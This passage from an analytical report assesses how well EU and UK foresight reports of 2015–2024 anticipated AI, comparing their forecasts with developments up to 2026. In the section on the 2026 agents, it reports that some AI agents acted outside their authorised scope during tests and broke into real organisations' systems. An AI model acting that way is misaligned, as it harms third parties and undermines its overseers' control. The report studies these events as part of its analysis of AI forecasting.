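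None of the general reports in the table brings such measures together. The British Ministry of Defence comes closest by describing a trend towards societies that depend on AI, but it gives no measure of it.

Some of the closest evidence so far is about individuals. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both findings concern short periods and single tasks, so they cannot show that a society is losing control. But a foresight team could adapt these methods, for example by measuring for each edition of its report how often officials change an AI system's recommendations and how well they do the same work without AI.

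## How well did earlier editions anticipate AI?

Earlier foresight teams correctly expected machines to take on more work and more decisions. They were less accurate about which work would change first. The EU's teams wrote mainly about self-driving vehicles and robots, but programs that write text and computer code spread faster. The UK's first AI scenarios have been more accurate so far, but officials wrote them in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and only three years have passed since then.

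### Eight forecasts and what happened

The EU network ESPAS published its second report, *Global Trends to 2030*, in 2015, and its third, by Gaub (2019), has the same main title. The table includes every forecast in the two reports' technology chapters that is specifically about AI, robots or automation and has a date or a number. It also includes two undated claims by Gaub about machine intelligence and jobs, because her whole chapter covers a period up to 2025. The last row is the nearest-term forecast among the key findings of the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024).

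| Edition and page | Forecast | Deadline | Record by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAS 2015, p. 33 | Autonomous decision-making will rise rapidly | 2030 | On course |
| ESPAS 2015, p. 34 | Robots, nanotechnology and AI should replace people in repetitive production and even household services | 2030 | Not yet due |
| ESPAS 2015, p. 34 | Self-teaching algorithms will let vehicles, small drones and humanoid robots operate autonomously | About 2025 | Partly right for vehicles, too early for humanoid robots |
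| ESPAS 2019, p. 28 | Machine intelligence begins to rival human intelligence | 2025 | Broadly right, but very uneven between tasks |
| ESPAS 2019, p. 28 | Drivers, mail sorters and telephone operators are among the hardest hit, and change is gradual | 2025 | Wrong about drivers so far, mostly right about the pace of job losses |
| ESPAS 2019, p. 29 | Four estimates of automation, including 47% of US jobs at risk and 14% of jobs in OECD countries highly automatable | 2030 for one estimate, none for the others | Cannot be marked |
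| ESPAS 2019, p. 30 | "Tipping points" for robots and services, for AI in white-collar jobs, and for driverless cars and AI in decision-making | 2021, 2025 and 2026 | Cannot be marked |
| First UK AI scenarios, p. 10 | A few large companies will probably dominate the most advanced AI | "Next few years" | Right |

Humanoid robots are still a long way off. The best systems of late 2024 scored only 2 out of 5 for robotic intelligence on the OECD's indicators. But driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several cities by 2025, though most cars still had drivers.

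Nobody can mark the two rows with the most numbers as right or wrong. The estimates of 47% and 14% describe what machines could do, but employers may never choose to use them that way. The tipping points are average answers from a 2015 survey of more than 800 technology executives and experts. Gaub's chart gives each one a label and a year but no threshold, so "driverless cars" in 2026 could mean the first robot taxi in a city or a tenth of all traffic.

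The UK Ministry of Defence's older editions pose a similar problem. UK Ministry of Defence (2014), which included automation among its themes, looked ahead to 2045, so much of it cannot be checked yet. The 2018 edition made automation and managing technological change two of its 16 focus areas. City Security Magazine's *Global Strategic Trends for security* quotes that edition's warnings that automation would probably spread faster than earlier economic transitions, that AI might disrupt jobs "at least in the short term", and that rogue actors could use it maliciously. Criminals have since done so, as in the data-extortion operation of August 2025 that Gabbard described to the US Senate. But none of the quoted warnings has a date or a number, and it is hard to imagine what would have proved the one about malicious use wrong.

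### What the forecasts missed

The largest error earlier editions made about AI's capabilities was misjudging the order in which they would arrive. In 2015 ESPAS wrote that the areas of the next major innovations were "mostly known" (p. 56), and listed big data, nanotechnology, biosciences, advanced robotics and automation, and supercomputers. It added that surprises might occur.

The studies Gaub collected four years later reached broadly similar conclusions. McKinsey's researchers considered physical activities the most susceptible to automation, and the OECD's considered jobs that need little education the most exposed. Frey and Osborne, who produced the 47% estimate, came closer, because they put most office and administrative workers in the first wave alongside drivers. By June 2026 the Government Office for Science named software development and cybersecurity, which employ highly educated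 people who work at a screen, as fields that AI had already transformed.

ESPAS was right in 2015 that new technologies were spreading faster. Its examples were electricity, which took 25 years to reach general use, and the sequencing of the human genome, which became routine within ten. ChatGPT reportedly reached a million users in five days, and by late 2025 it had around 800 million weekly users, four times as many as in mid-2024. Gaub expected change in the labour market to be "incremental", and total employment so far supports this. But she did not foresee that people could adopt a technology this quickly with so little effect on jobs.

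She did classify technology well. Her report separates megatrends from "catalysts", which unfold over six months to five years and speed up or slow down other trends. She put technology among the catalysts. That label fits AI better than "megatrend" does, and it implies that officials should check on AI more often than on ageing. In 2024, ESPAS instead listed technology as one of ten trends in a single category.

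Earlier editions had a mixed record of anticipating how AI would affect other trends, but they did better on demography than the 2024 report. In 2015 ESPAS wrote that technological innovation could help offset the fall in Europe's workforce, and that self-driving cars and smart homes would help older people live independently. Gaub argued that a smaller population need not mean a weaker economy, because future economies would need fewer workers. The 2024 report's chapter on demography doesn't mention AI, although two earlier ESPAS reports had connected the subjects.

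Conversely, Gaub wrote that low-skilled migration had slowed the development of new technology in food and farming, because employers with enough workers had little reason to buy machines. If she is right, a country's migration policy affects how quickly its farms automate.

Gaub clearly missed AI's effect on energy demand. She expected world energy consumption to grow by 1.7% a year because there would be more people with more money, and she discussed cars and energy storage but not data centres. Her treatment of democracy is harder to judge. She expected more fake news and election meddling by 2030, which looks right, but she attributed them to social media and the misuse of data and did not mention software that can write fake news.

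### Language models before 2022

Neither the technology chapter of the 2015 report nor the main text of the 2019 report mentions general-purpose language models. The closest passages are about their uses. In 2015 ESPAS expected people and machines to communicate through "vocal and digital interfaces" (p. 36). Gaub wrote that AI could improve older people's social connections and emotional health (p. 28), which is roughly what some people now use chatbots for. She also listed telephone operators among the repetitive jobs she expected to decline, but she did not attribute this to machines learning to hold a conversation.

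This was a reasonable omission in 2015, since Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until 2017. More evidence was available in 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs on many subjects, two months before Gaub's report came out. Horizon scanning is supposed to find early signs like this, though a scanning team would also have found many other promising inventions that year, most of which came to little.

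The method probably made the omission more likely. Gaub writes that a trend becomes more reliable "the longer the data trail", which favours trends such as ageing over anything new. ESPAS went further in 2015, when it sorted its material into projections, uncertainties and wild cards, and gave the development of new technologies as an example of what is "largely determined by what already exists". A team that sorts technology this way will extend the technologies it knows about. ESPAS's wild cards for technology were longer lives, a major cyber-war and a backlash over ethics or privacy, and did not include a jump in what AI could do.

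### Did the first AI scenarios contain the present?

The Government Office for Science prepared its first AI scenarios for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The report is dated January 2024, but the office says it was published in April 2025. The scenarios describe 2030, so it is too early for a final judgement, but they can be compared with the state of AI in mid-2026, less than halfway through the period.

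| Scenario | Summary for 2030 | Match with mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Highly capable but unpredictable open source models cause harm through misuse and accidents | Partial: free models have improved greatly, but a few companies still lead |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Capable narrow systems automate jobs, firms profit and the public objects | Partial: the leading systems are general, and evidence on jobs is mixed |
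| AI "Wild West" | Many owners, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and tools for malicious use multiply | Partial: malicious use has grown, but the best systems are more than moderately capable |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Systems with high general capability spread rapidly through the economy and daily life, and one may be impossible to evaluate fully | Closest |
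| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than many expected, and investors look elsewhere | Poor: spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled from 2023 to 2025 |

An official who had worked through all five scenarios in 2023 would have considered most of the main features of 2026, including free models that rival commercial ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model in January 2025, which it had trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors had spent.

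None of the five short summaries mentions AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, although the Office later described the shift from "passive chatbots" to agents as one of the main changes since 2023. The Office also left out any future that was "largely benign or favourable" because it wanted every scenario to give policymakers something to solve.

The Office warned in the first report that parts of it might soon become outdated. When it revised the scenarios in 2026, it rewrote all the evidence behind the critical uncertainties but kept the uncertainties themselves with small changes, chiefly by making job losses a separate question. Because AI changes so quickly, a general trend report that has to stay useful for five years might do better to print only the questions and put the answers on a page that its authors can update.

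The Office also changed its judgement of the worst outcomes. In the first report, it wrote that many experts considered existential risks very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to them. In the second, one of its own key findings is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene.

### The agents of 2026 and the scenario for 2030

The second set of scenarios came out on 15 June 2026. In the following weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope during tests and broken into real organisations' systems.

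The Office's scenario summaries mention misaligned systems only in Take-Off, a version of 2030 in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The agents that broke out of their tests were much less capable than that. A hospital trust or an electricity company that prepared for misaligned AI only as part of Take-Off would therefore have expected it in the wrong year. The Office's key findings are more useful than the summaries because they include AI systems operating outside human control among the risks that could cause significant harm "even without dramatic capability improvements".

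The incidents don't show that Take-Off has begun. That scenario also requires a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities, widespread job losses and a race in which developers neglect safety. An agent exceeding its instructions isn't evidence of any of these. The incidents also don't meet Bengio and colleagues' strict definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had identified them.

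The Office's scenarios combine two questions in a single uncertainty called "security": whether AI systems will act as intended, and how effectively malicious people will exploit them. The events of 2026 weaken the assumption that the two can be treated as one, because the agents broke into other organisations without a criminal directing them. To stress-test for this, a planner would need a scenario with moderate capability, strong protection against criminals and poor control of the company's own agents, a combination that a single security score cannot represent.

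### Can a scenario be wrong?

Foresight teams object to having their reports judged on accuracy. Gaub objects most strongly, writing that foresight "does not necessarily have to be accurate" and that her report's success depends on the action it generates, not on whether 2030 resembles it. If readers in 2030 find the report amusing, she hopes it will be because Europe acted on it.

A warning can be useful even if what it predicts never happens. If a report predicts a shortage of nurses and the government trains more of them, the shortage may never come, but that wouldn't make the report a failure. However, this reasoning also lets the team behind a report excuse any warning that doesn't come true by claiming that it influenced policy. Distinguishing a successful warning from a false alarm requires evidence that officials read the report and changed what they did because of it, and such evidence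 is scarce.

The objection also applies to less of these reports than it seems to. Gaub calls megatrends "irreversible certainties", and in 2015 ESPAS described its work as "providing predictions of what could happen". A defence that applies to scenarios does not extend to claims about trends made with this much confidence.

A set of scenarios can be judged by whether it included what later happened. Five years before COVID-19, ESPAS's 2015 list of game-changers included a major pandemic that would disrupt health services, transport and banking, but it had nothing comparable on AI.

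However, containing the actual outcome is too easy a test for a broad enough set of scenarios. Gaub ends with two scenarios for 2030. In one, Europe acts and nearly everything improves: people stay in charge of the main jobs, and an international agreement keeps them in charge of lethal decisions in war. In the other, Europe does nothing and nearly everything gets worse, including an "unchecked evolution of superintelligence" that replaces human intelligence. She expects the real future to fall somewhere in between, which is almost certain because almost any future would. The second scenario still deserves some credit for including superintelligence in an official EU picture of 2030 when few governments discussed it. The 2024 report has no scenarios and does not mention superintelligence by name.

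An exam board using Gaub's report in 2019 to plan for the next ten years would have read that workers needed lifelong learning and that machines would take over repetitive jobs. It might have added courses for retrained drivers. Nothing in the report would have led it to ask whether essays written at home would still show what a student knew. The first UK AI scenarios would have prompted the board to ask this, but by then students were already using ChatGPT.

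### How far off are long-range forecasts?

Successive ESPAS reports forecast the same things, which provides some evidence of their accuracy. In 2015 ESPAS expected the world's population to peak at around 8.3 billion towards 2030. Four years later it projected 8.6 billion for that year, a revision of less than 4%. In 2015 it also expected more than 50 billion devices to be connected to the internet in 2020. Noonan and colleagues later put the 2020 figure at 30.4 billion. If both figures count the same kinds of device, the forecast was about 65% too high after only five years. ESPAS nevertheless raised its forecast for 2030 from 125 billion devices in the 2019 edition to 200 billion in the 2024 edition.

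Gaub reports that only 60% of predictions about migration were accurate, though she does not explain how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate. She also writes that forecasts of war have tended to overestimate the effect of technological progress. The forecasts for connected devices and humanoid robots fit that pattern.

For AI's mental abilities, the recent error has instead been to expect too little progress. The OECD scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues started from AI completing software tasks of about two hours in October 2025. If that length had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about three hours by February 2026, or less than ten minutes more in their fastest scenario. The Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours for that month, up from about 4 minutes in March 2024, which means the length doubled roughly every three months.

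Part of the gap may be due to METR's revision of its test tasks in January 2026. The figure also covers only software tasks that AI completes about half the time, a success rate too low for work such as accounting. Even so, within four months the measured figure was far above the fastest of four scenarios meant to cover the years to 2030.
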